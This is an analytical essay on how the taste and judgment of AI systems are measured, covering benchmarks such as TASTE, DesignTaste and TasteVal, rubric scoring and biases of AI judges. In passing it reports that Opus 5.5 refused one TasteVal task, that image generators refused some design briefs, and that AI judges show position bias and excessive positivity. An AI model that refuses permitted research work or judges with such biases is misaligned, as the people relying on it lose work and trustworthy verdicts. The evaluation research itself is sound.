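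Across the three kinds of image, the ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.54 for unrelated people. So genes and a shared upbringing seem to explain only a modest part of the differences in people's private taste.

### What better judging procedures can change

Training can teach judges to use a scale in the same way, which would make the marks of strict film critics and generous students easier to compare. It can also replace the judges' standards with the trainer's. Cseh and Jeffries describe a study in which psychology postgraduates reached high agreement on a drawing task after training, practice and discussion. This agreement is hard to interpret because the judges may have learned to see the work better or may just have adopted a common rule. Amabile's technique avoids the problem by not training judges, but the judges agree less as a result.

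Hiding who made a work prevents reputation, sex and nationality from influencing the verdict. Juries preferred men in the piano competitions that Asmat and colleagues studied, and if that preference was a bias, a screen in front of the pianists might have helped the women. But the wine judges did not know what they were drinking, and most still failed to repeat their scores. Averaging the judges' scores reduces that inconsistency only if the judges have not influenced one another.

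A competition could also use duplicate samples to help test whether its judges are good critics in Hume's sense. If organisers kept only the tenth of wine judges who stayed within one medal group, some would have passed by luck, so a second test would be needed. Selecting judges who agree with the rest of the panel would also raise reliability. But if most of the restaurant's panel shared Chiara's taste, this would exclude David, even though he repeats his marks as exactly as she does.

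## Tests that score AI against expert panels

A test builder can keep every judge and select among their verdicts, instead of selecting judges who agree. Baig and colleagues did this in TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), in which a model reads two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The models scored low, but how to interpret their scores depends on how Baig and colleagues turned the researchers' preferences into an answer key.

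### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals that were rated. It first read 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship and inferred a question that could have prompted each one. Baig and colleagues kept 45 questions, including some of their own. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a mostly automated selection kept three per question, for a total of 135. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, so few of the 135 were plainly bad. This probably lowered agreement between the raters.

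Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time researcher's) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of solo work and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

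The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so each could serve as a check on the other. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal when comparing two for the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

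The initial agreement of 53% is barely above the 50% expected by chance, and discussion alone did not improve it. Agreement reached 68% only when researchers had discussed the proposals and were still strongly confident. That figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points.

Next, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that the confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This raised agreement to 83% but left very few pairs, so they also paired proposals that answered different questions. For those, the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, 18 with a shared question and 74 with different questions.

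The ten researchers each rated about 54 proposals, which could have yielded roughly 14,000 comparisons, but TASTE keeps fewer than 1% of them. Each gold label is the preference of one confident researcher, so the labels reflect the panel's collective judgment less than the setup suggests. Two researchers supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 labels, which together make up 71% of the test.

### Model scores and their margin of error

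Of the nineteen models tested, the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. Experienced researchers would match an estimated 77%.

If a program guesses on 92 pairs, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points, so it would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range and the other models are inside it. Testing many models also makes a high top score more likely. If nineteen programs guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, and their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The nineteen models' scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. This comparison is rough because the models have similar tendencies and answered the same pairs, but the ranking as a whole looks much like the result of guessing.

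Two results suggest that Fable 5 did better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more before answering. On the 74 pairs with different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions, which guessing would rarely achieve. On the 18 pairs with a shared question, it scored only 31%. Baig and colleagues had asked the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models had the same instruction but often decided on that basis anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the shared-question pairs by an average of 17 points, but that is only about three of the 18 pairs.

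The standard error understates the uncertainty because the pairs share proposals. The 92 pairs contain only 50 proposals, and four appear ten times each, so a model that misjudges one of those four can get ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs that include none of the four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the estimate for researchers was about 70%. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 8, which is within the margin of error for 52 pairs. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 56% to 40%.

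The 77% figure is an estimate, because for many pairs of proposals, no researcher in the other discussion pair had rated both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from those two researchers' ratings and checked whether the proposal with the gold label scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. They think 77% is slightly too low, because mixing two people's scores adds noise. But they chose the filters partly because these raised agreement in the same data, which inflates the estimate.

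The researchers also had an advantage over the models because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before discussion, their agreement on pairs with different questions was 59%, even with strong confidence and a two-point gap, which is about the same as Fable 5's score on a different set of pairs. By the earlier formula for the agreement ceiling, a system that always gave the majority verdict could score up to about 87%, so 77% is not an upper limit.

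Newer models did not do clearly better than older ones. The five models released before April 2026 averaged 50%, and the seven released in July 2026 averaged 52%. Models do better when research judgment is scored by its results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 matched expert results with less than half the compute.

### Predicting one researcher's preferences

Each gold label is one person's preference, so a model could do better by learning about that person. Baig and colleagues tried giving models the researchers' ratings of other proposals as examples, in addition to the rubric. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggested that they were checking which techniques each researcher liked. Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut and left the examples out of the main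 test. It is a shortcut if the aim is to measure general research judgment, but knowing that a researcher dislikes a technique is a good way to predict that researcher's choice.

The models' preferences also differed systematically from the researchers'. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel and, separately, which was more important. The models' novelty judgments correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but only at −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own. Their importance judgments correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences and at 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers'. The models could apparently recognise novelty but gave it little weight. Chiara and David may differ in the same way if both notice that a song is familiar but only one of them counts that as an advantage.

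### Leaving out the close calls

TASTE's filters remove close calls, which are the cases where taste matters most. A researcher with two good ideas and time for only one needs help with the kind of pair that TASTE leaves out. A gap of two points on a five-point scale is closer to Hume's comparison of Ogilby with Milton, where he thought the difference in quality was obvious.

Baig and colleagues looked for cases where people agree because human judgment is their only source of truth, and when people disagree, the right answer is unclear. The agreement ceiling supports this choice. With agreement at 53%, a system that always gave the majority verdict would match a single researcher only about 62% of the time. The best possible score would then be only 12 points above guessing, and telling models apart within that range would take far more than 92 pairs.

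The filters also remove less disagreement than the objection implies, because they depend on one researcher's confidence and scores rather than on agreement between researchers. If David is sure that one playlist deserves a 5 and another a 2, his preference can become a gold label even if every other curator disagrees. In TASTE, the other two researchers mostly agreed with the gold label on 63 pairs, mostly disagreed on 16, split evenly on six and gave no clear preference on seven. A model that sided with them on the 16 disputed pairs would lose marks. Fable 5 matched the gold label on 64% of the 63 pairs and 56% of the 16, but the second figure represents only nine pairs.

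A score on TASTE is therefore evidence of whether a model notices a large difference that one confident expert sees, but weak evidence of how well the model would choose between two good proposals. A second test could use the unfiltered ratings to score models on how well they predict how expert opinion divides. Baig and colleagues share these ratings with safety researchers on request.

### What discussion changed

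Discussion may raise agreement by correcting mistakes or by making people conform. The design of TASTE rules out the simplest kind of conformity because it measures agreement with a second pair who took no part in the conversation. If one researcher gives way to a partner, the two will agree more, but that alone does not bring them closer to the other pair. Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion just averages two opinions. They averaged researchers' confident solo scores with their partners' solo scores. These averages agreed with the other pair 57% of the time, compared with 59% for the confident solo scores alone and 68% for confident scores after discussion.

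The discussions also suggest that there were some mistakes to correct. Fable 5 summarised the transcripts and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
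| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A colleague can clear up the misreadings, gaps in knowledge and unclear wording, which together make up 32% of the cases. Only the differences in weighting (21%) are clearly a matter of taste. Whether a technique would work is a question of fact, although nobody knew the answer at the time. An AI model sorted the cases, so the percentages are approximate.

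But if discussion had corrected many mistakes, agreement should have risen overall. Instead, it fell slightly, rising among strongly confident researchers and falling among the others. This could happen if people whose reasons held up in discussion stayed confident and the others became less sure. Discussion would then have shown which judgments were more reliable without improving them, which is still useful to someone building a test.

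The sample is too small to decide between these explanations. The researcher who supplied the most gold labels agreed with the other pair in 59% of all solo comparisons and in 62% of the confident ones after discussion. Most of the improvement therefore comes from 28 comparisons by six colleagues.

Discussion can also hide a real difference of taste. In one conversation, a researcher preferred a proposal for a simple first experiment, while a colleague found it unoriginal and preferred another. They agreed to disagree, but the first researcher ended up giving both proposals a 3. TASTE does not pair proposals with equal scores, so the test could not include that researcher's preference. Asking the researchers to rate the same proposals alone some weeks later would help distinguish corrected misreadings, which should last, from polite concessions, which might not.

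### Pairs that give the answer away

The researchers in TASTE agreed too little at first. Wu and colleagues had the opposite problem when they piloted TasteBench, a benchmark unrelated to the food study of the same name. Three experts compared 250 pairs of posters and other images, brand designs, books and technical designs, and were unanimous on 247. Such high agreement usually means that the pairs were too easy. The benchmark also required at least 60% of the experts to agree on a pair, but with three experts and two options, at least two always agree, so the rule could never exclude a pair.

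Five AI models each chose the experts' preferred item in every pair of books, brand designs and technical designs. When all the models score perfectly in a category, Wu and colleagues treat it as unmeasured rather than solved. The models' scores differed only on the 80 pairs of images, where they ranged from 84% to 91%, a difference of six pairs.

Wu and colleagues found two more faults in the pilot by testing rules that ignore the designs. Always choosing the first item scored 95.6%, because the better item usually came first. Choosing by a telltale word in the filename scored 91.2%. The models saw the pairs with the sides shuffled, so position cannot explain their perfect scores.

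Test builders can easily fix both faults by randomising which item comes first and removing revealing words from filenames. Shuffling 107 of the pairs reduced the share with the better item first from 91.6% to 49.5%. Wu and colleagues recommend publishing the models' scores next to those of simple rules that ignore the work, since such rules should score about 50%.

Shuffling does not make an easy pair harder. Wu and colleagues tried to select a harder subset, but the models still scored 100% on everything except images, so the next version needs new pairs. Pairs on which most but not all experts agree would be better candidates.

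A playlist test could easily have similar faults. If the good playlists came from professional curators and the bad ones from a random generator, a model might tell them apart by their length or how the song titles are written. TASTE largely avoids this problem because one model wrote all the proposals in the same format and at about the same length.

### Testing what models make

In DesignTaste, Chen and colleagues tested how well AI models make designs rather than how well they judge them. They took 333 winning works from the ADC Annual Awards, an international design competition, and 100 winning posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. An AI model wrote a brief for each work, giving its subject and purpose but leaving its appearance open. Six image generators each made one design per brief. Chen and colleagues dropped 30 ADC briefs that at least one generator refused,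 which left 403. The AI model that had written the briefs then scored every design, including the winners, without being told which was which.

ArtArk, the only generator to beat the winners on average, scored 79.6 out of 100 on posters, compared with 78.3 for the winners. It scored higher than the winning poster on 57 briefs and lower on 35. On the ADC briefs it scored higher on 148 and lower on 141, a difference small enough to be chance. The generators did worst on originality, where they trailed the winning posters by 6 to 16 points.

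In TASTE and the pilot by Wu and colleagues, people compared the same items as the models did. In DesignTaste, the only human judgment is the original juries' choice of award winners. The juries never saw the generated designs, and they judged the winners against other entries rather than against a brief that a model wrote afterwards. Only one AI judge therefore compared the generated designs with the winners, and Chen and colleagues did not check its scores against those of designers.

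This judge's scores may not reflect the juries' taste. It gave the winning posters an average of 7.0 out of 10 for visual organisation, while the six generators' averages ranged from 7.6 to 8.3. The generators may be better at layout, or the judge may give higher scores to conventional layouts, whereas the juries also rewarded experimental posters. Having the judge score entries that did not win would be a useful check, because a judge that cannot tell winners from losers is a poor substitute for the juries.

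Each generator also made only one image per brief, so the scores do not show how much its designs vary between attempts. For the ADC briefs, the winner's image was the first picture on its web page, which might show only a detail or a still from a film.

Baig and colleagues used human judges in a small test of how well models write proposals. In December 2025, they entered two model-written proposals in the first selection round for the fellowship, without telling the selectors that models had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, even though people had picked both as the best of 40. In a separate comparison, model-written proposals beat human-written ones about half the time. But the raters agreed with one another only about half the time, so this result doesn't show that the proposals were equally good.

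## Rubrics and AI judges in place of human raters

Expert judgment is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals took over an hour on average for each comparison of finished office work. Evaluators reduce the time and expense mainly with rubrics, which replace one overall verdict with narrower questions, and with AI judges, which answer the questions in place of people. Many tests use both.

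### From a verdict to a checklist

Using a rubric, a rater could score the restaurant's playlist separately on whether the songs last two hours, whether any artist appears twice and whether the pace drops towards closing time. The total is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. If the total is low, the agent's developer can see which criteria lowered it and act on them.

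*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) tested how the wording of a rubric affects agreement between AI judges. Coding agents turned website designs into working sites, and three judges from different companies scored the records of 92 runs. The average kappa between judges was 0.46 with eight criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced front-end engineers.

The engineers tied their scores to events that anyone can find in the record. To earn 4 out of 5 for handling colours and fonts, for example, an agent had to create a shared style file before it built the parts of the page that use it. Judges can check whether that happened, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as "good planning". The two rubrics also differed in length and in how they defined each score, so a model told to write observable criteria might have done as well as the engineers.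 Most of the improvement came from one judge, Gemini. Its agreement with each of the other two judges rose by 0.21, while the agreement between those two barely changed (0.63 to 0.64).

These kappas measure agreement among AI judges. A human expert also compared the finished sites in pairs, and on individual runs the expert's preferences agreed with the AI judges' rubric scores with a kappa of only 0.06. Some disagreement might be reasonable, because the rubric covered working methods and the expert was comparing finished sites. But a separate AI judge that scored the sites' appearance agreed with the expert only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.08. Over all the runs, the expert and the AI judges did rank the same agent last. Clear criteria had made the scores more reliable, but the scores were still not a good guide to which site a person would prefer.

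### Meeting a request and being good

In *MIRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use rubrics to test systems that generate music from written requests. They adapted 100 requests from users of the music service Mureka. A language model drafted a rubric for each, and a music expert revised it. One request is for upbeat combat music for a video game set on open plains, with flutes, wind textures and African drums. Six of the twelve criteria in its rubric restate the request. The other six cover what the request seems to imply, including a "bright and cheerful major-key tonality" and no long introduction.

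Music experts then rated how fully each generated clip met its criteria. The researchers told them to judge whether the music fulfilled the request, not whether they liked it, and excluded quality and listeners' preferences from the study's scope. A clip could therefore meet all twelve criteria and still be dull. For the restaurant, such a score would show whether an agent had followed the brief, but not which of two playlists that followed it was better. Only one expert rated each clip, so the study also cannot show how much experts agree on whether a clip fulfills a request.

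Asking whether an output fulfils a rubric's criteria moves some of the taste judgement into writing the rubric. The game request never mentions a major key, and another composer might have wanted something more tense. The guidelines told reviewers to remove personal preferences and overly specific guesses, but each request had only one reviewer, so nobody knows whether a second would have kept the same criteria. If Chiara wrote the rubric, it could raise agreement by requiring what she prefers, as a stricter brief could.

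A weighted sum also misses how parts of a work affect each other. Suppose guests enjoy a playlist with a few comic songs, or one with a few mournful songs, but find the mixture jarring. Any rubric that adds points for each feature gives the highest score to the playlist with both. The evaluator could add a criterion for that combination, but twelve criteria form 66 pairs, and it is hard to know in advance which ones matter. Collecting an overall verdict alongside the scores is safer. If curators keep preferring one of two playlists with the same score, the rubric is missing something.

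### How AI judges go wrong

An AI judge costs much less than a person but makes errors of its own. Researchers have found that an answer's length, style and position can sway the judge's verdict. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that an AI judge's scores varied between runs, so much that in the worst cases they were almost arbitrary.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, measured how presentation order affects an AI judge's verdicts. The judge compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals by four models, then compared every pair again in the opposite order. It was not one of the four, so it could not favour its own work. On 250 pairs (21%), it changed its verdict or declared a tie at least once. They published these pairs separately and ranked the models on the rest. Counting the 250 as ties left the ranking unchanged, and a second AI judge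 produced the same ranking. If every unstable verdict had gone against the ranking, closely ranked models could have swapped places, but the top two would still have beaten the bottom two.

Shuffling which item comes first takes less computation than judging each pair in both orders. It stops position bias from consistently favouring one agent, but it does not show which verdicts depended on position.

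Three computer science students also judged 90 of the pairs. The AI judge had been stable on 60 of these, and the students reached a clear majority on 39 of the 60. The judge agreed with the majority on 34 of those 39 pairs (87%), but the 39 are fewer than half of the original 90 and, like the filtered pairs in TASTE, exclude the close calls. Across all their choices, the students agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.238).

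Wang and colleagues used another check. They put a subtle flaw into one part of a proposal and, in another copy, reworded the same part without harming it. The judge clearly favoured the original over the flawed copies but treated the harmless rewordings as ties, so it was responding to more than wording. This check would suit playlists well, since an evaluator could replace one song with a jarring one in one copy and with an equally suitable one in another.

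The form of the question matters too. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using the same audio model, MusicFlamingo, to check clips against their criteria:

| Method | Correlation with experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the clip meets the criterion and use the probability of "yes" | 0.69 |
| Ask for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.55 |
| Have the model describe the clip and a text model score the description | 0.44 |

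The description probably loses details that a criterion asks about, because the model writes it without knowing the criteria.

Even a correct ranking may not reveal a weakness that all the candidates share. *MixAssist* (Clemens and Marasović, 2025) used an AI judge to rank three audio models' advice on mixing music, and human experts confirmed its choice of the best model. When producers used that model during real mixing work, it conversed well but analysed the audio poorly.

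### Giving the judge a listener's profile

A judge without information about the audience can only apply a general idea of quality. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge used at Spotify that was given a profile of each listener. The language model GPT-4.1 turned 90 days of a person's listening into a short profile of their interests, habits and preferred formats. The same model then used the profile and information about an episode to decide whether the episode suited that person. It also chose between two lists of three episodes from different recommendation systems.

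The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with 277 episode ratings from 47 participants. Given one episode that suited a listener and one that did not, the judge had about a 64% chance of identifying the suitable one, compared with 50% for guessing. Its choice between the lists matched the participant's in 31 of 47 cases (66%), with a margin of error of about 14 points. When given the raw listening history instead of the profile, it matched 29. A simple measure of text similarity matched 24, about half.

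The judge's errors were systematic. It approved 17% of the episodes against the listener's opinion, which fits a known tendency of language models to be too positive. It also declared only one tie between lists, while the participants declared eight, so it sometimes picked a winner where they had no preference.

Participants said their choices depended on the host, the tone, how well they knew a show and how varied the list was. Some found that their profile left out favourite hosts or reflected only recent listening. Profiles can also be too general to help. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) uses similar profiles to fill in missing ratings of films and books. Its example profile describes a viewer who enjoys complex storylines and gives lower ratings to films that lack depth, which would probably fit many people.

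The judge's 66% match with participants' choices is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants would make the same choice again. Each participant chose between the lists only once, so the judge's score may be close to the best possible or well below it.

### Comparing a judge with the experts

The public part of the GDPval benchmark contains 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared unlabeled results from people and AI models, often considering style and layout as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

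The five-point gap makes the automated grader look nearly as good as possible, but 71% is not the maximum. If every comparison has two possible verdicts, the earlier formula for the agreement ceiling gives

(1 + √(2 × 0.71 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.82

so a grader that always gave the majority verdict could match a single expert up to 82% of the time. The automated grader is 16 points above guessing and may be as much as 16 points below that ceiling.

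Random errors by the automated grader largely cancel out over 220 tasks, but a steady preference for one model's style does not. Two graders that each agree with experts 66% of the time could therefore rank the same models differently. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by experts and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute for it.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

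Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test, which needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. With Ben, Chiara and David each accepting or rejecting the same 100 tracks, it works like this:

1. Set Ben's answers aside. On each track, count how many of the other two curators Ben agrees with, and how many the model agrees with.
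2. Calculate ρ(model), the share of tracks on which the model does at least as well as Ben, and ρ(Ben), the share on which Ben does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(Ben) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for Chiara and David, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the curators.

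The allowance, ε, can decide whether the model wins. Suppose the model does better than Ben on ten tracks, Ben does better on ten others, and they tie on the remaining 80. Each then does at least as well as the other on 90% of the tracks. The model cannot win with ε = 0, but it wins with ε = 0.1 (p ≈ 0.014). Evaluators should therefore choose ε before they see the data.

At least one model passed the test on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used the test with three graduate students, 120 questions and ε = 0.1. Its AI judge beat two of the three students and passed. The judge checked answers against a known correct answer, so passing is not evidence that it could judge taste.

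The test is limited on matters of taste because a model that always gives the majority answer would easily beat a curator with unusual but stable preferences. Replacing the curator with that model would remove the curator's taste from the panel. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that accounts for minority opinions, which is the better choice when the evaluator wants to know how opinion divides.

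### When several answers are defensible

A rater can sometimes find more than one answer reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose 100 curators have to say whether a music track suits a dinner. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, thirty think only "no" is, and forty could defend either. The track gets 70% approval if those forty all answer "yes" and 30% if they all answer "no", so the majority verdict can flip without anyone changing their opinion of the track.

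When raters must choose a single answer, an AI judge that says "yes" when in doubt will seem to disagree with people who say "no" when in doubt, even if both find the same answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues proved that raters' underlying views cannot be recovered from these forced choices, even when raters make no mistakes. The remedy is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable, or to complete the set of options with one such as "either would do". In simulations for an early version of the work, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a good judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

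The agreement measure can matter as much as the options. In this invented example, two AI judges predict what share of a large panel of curators would accept each of four tracks.

| Track | Curators who accept | Judge X predicts | Judge Y predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Matches with the majority | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
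| Average error | | 27.5 points | 7.5 points |

Judge X matches the majority on every track but predicts near-unanimity on three tracks that split the panel 60 to 40. Judge Y gets the majority wrong on one close vote but predicts the split in opinion much more accurately. If the restaurant requires at least three quarters of the curators to accept a track, only track 4 qualifies based on the panel's answers. Judge Y's predictions lead to the same decision, but Judge X's would also admit tracks 1 and 2, which 40% of the curators reject.

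The evaluator can ask an AI judge to predict these shares directly, as in the example, and check the predictions on a sample of tracks that a real panel has heard. Running the judge many times and counting its verdicts is a poor way to estimate the shares, because its variation between runs may not reflect how people differ.

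## Tests that score judgment by later outcomes

Evaluators who use rubrics and AI judges still have to check them against human opinion. For some choices, they can avoid this by letting the agent choose and then looking at the result. If an agent decides which experiment to run next, the experiment's outcome shows whether the decision helped. An outcome test takes its gold labels from later events, such as a measured error rate, a passed software test, a citation or a public recommendation, rather than from the expert preferences that Baig and colleagues used.

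### Research taste as saved computing time

Oliver Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure one part of research taste: how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results for a given problem. Its eight tasks are small machine-learning projects, each with a numerical score. These tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they left out of the test. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of raw web text in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score is its average error at predicting good text in all nine languages.

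A strong programmer could score well with mediocre experiments, so the test divides the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of compute on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI models, or after 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data as it works, but its final score is calculated on a separate set.

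Twenty-four experts did the same job with the same Coder and the same limits, at least two per task, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Taste is then a ratio:

taste = computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. When two runs end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower one. The table shows some of the results. In the last column, a deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the best expert's solution as 1.

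| Model | Taste | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that beats the experts by more than the margin of error. Its lead is large when measured in computing time but small when measured by the final result, probably because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a slightly better score can correspond to many hours of computing. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the measure. The leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

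Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness visible in the transcripts but not in the scores. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

### What eight tasks and 24 experts can show

Sherburn and Jaffe compare the average of a model's six runs with the best expert attempt on each task, which is a tougher baseline than a typical expert. Each task had three experts on average, and the best of three would outperform about three quarters of their peers. The experts also spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. However, they were new to the set-up and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A monitoring model rejected between five and six of their proposals per run, mostly for leaving out details, compared with about one every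 two runs for Opus 5.5. An expert's run cost about $9,100 including salary, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favour the model more.

The small number of tasks is a bigger problem, because a model's ratio can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, which left seven. If its ratio on one of them had been a tenth as large, its average would have been 1.66 instead of 2.30. The published intervals account for the choice of tasks and for variation between a model's runs, but they treat the expert attempts as fixed, even though another 24 experts could have set a higher or lower baseline.

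The figure for Opus 5.5 is also indirect. Comparing a model directly with the experts measures how fast it passed their best score but not how far it exceeded that score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units. Opus 5.5 outperformed strong experts on these tasks, but the factor of 2.3 is rough. The trend is more reliable than any single figure because a different set of tasks would tend to raise or lower all the models' results together.

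One side experiment comes closer to taste-based work, where an agent making a playlist, for example, never has a score to improve on between attempts. On four tasks, the Researcher was no longer told how its work would be scored and received no scores along the way. Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried this version, so their results might have fallen as much.

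TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of a problem worth solving, which may be the harder part. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Decision points from old records

TasteVal requires somebody to carry out every choice. Asking about choices whose results are already on record avoids that work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked models which of two research ideas, both already tested by other people, had worked better. Leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on such pairs. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine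 learning experiments?* (2026), models trained on past outcomes have given the best results for research ideas.

An agent rarely chooses between two ideas in isolation, though. It chooses in the middle of a job, knowing what it has tried so far. Pan and colleagues therefore took the decision points for their test, which they call "forks", from records of 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 runs on machine-learning research tasks. They found forks in two kinds of record:

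- **Parallel attempts.** Two attempts at the same task proceed alike up to some point and then diverge, and one ends with a better result. In one case, the task was to repair a language model with a corrupted table of word representations. One attempt retrained the table and reduced the model's error from 10.5 to 7.4, while the other rescaled the table and only reached 10.1.
- **Detours.** Within a single attempt, an agent tries one approach, hits a failure and succeeds with another approach. The two options are the approach it abandoned and the one that worked.

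GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, cut each one just before the decision and described both options in neutral words. It considered 4,657 possible forks and kept 1,809. It rejected some, for example, because the better option was obvious only in hindsight. Four other models then removed 1,080 forks that all four could answer from the wording of the options alone, and another 227 on which they did not all confirm the answer after reading the full record. That left 502 questions.

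The four models in the last filter saw which attempt had passed, so their agreement shows that the answer matches the record but not that the choice caused the result. A human check addressed this better, because its two reviewers could answer that neither option was better or that the choice did not explain the result. Each reviewer read 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. They gave no clear preference in 28 of their 200 judgments, and 170 of the other 172 matched the recorded answer. Detours have a further problem, because the agent's second approach may have worked partly because of what it learned from the first.

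Each tested model saw the record up to the fork and had to pick the better option twice, once with the options in each order. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 59.5%. Both may have had an advantage, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and GPT-5.5 was one of the two models that had produced the software records.

Accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead a model had to look. Fourteen models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was already visible in the record, but 21% when the better option would become clear only after a completed check, such as running a test, or after more substantial work. The 158 questions with a visible fact test careful reading more than foresight. The models may have done poorly on the 69 hardest questions because they lack foresight, or because the outcomes depended on luck. A human score on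 the same questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

Pan and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B to choose better. They showed one copy of the model which option had worked and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a second copy, which had not been shown the answer, to reason the same way. On forks from software tasks outside the training data, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

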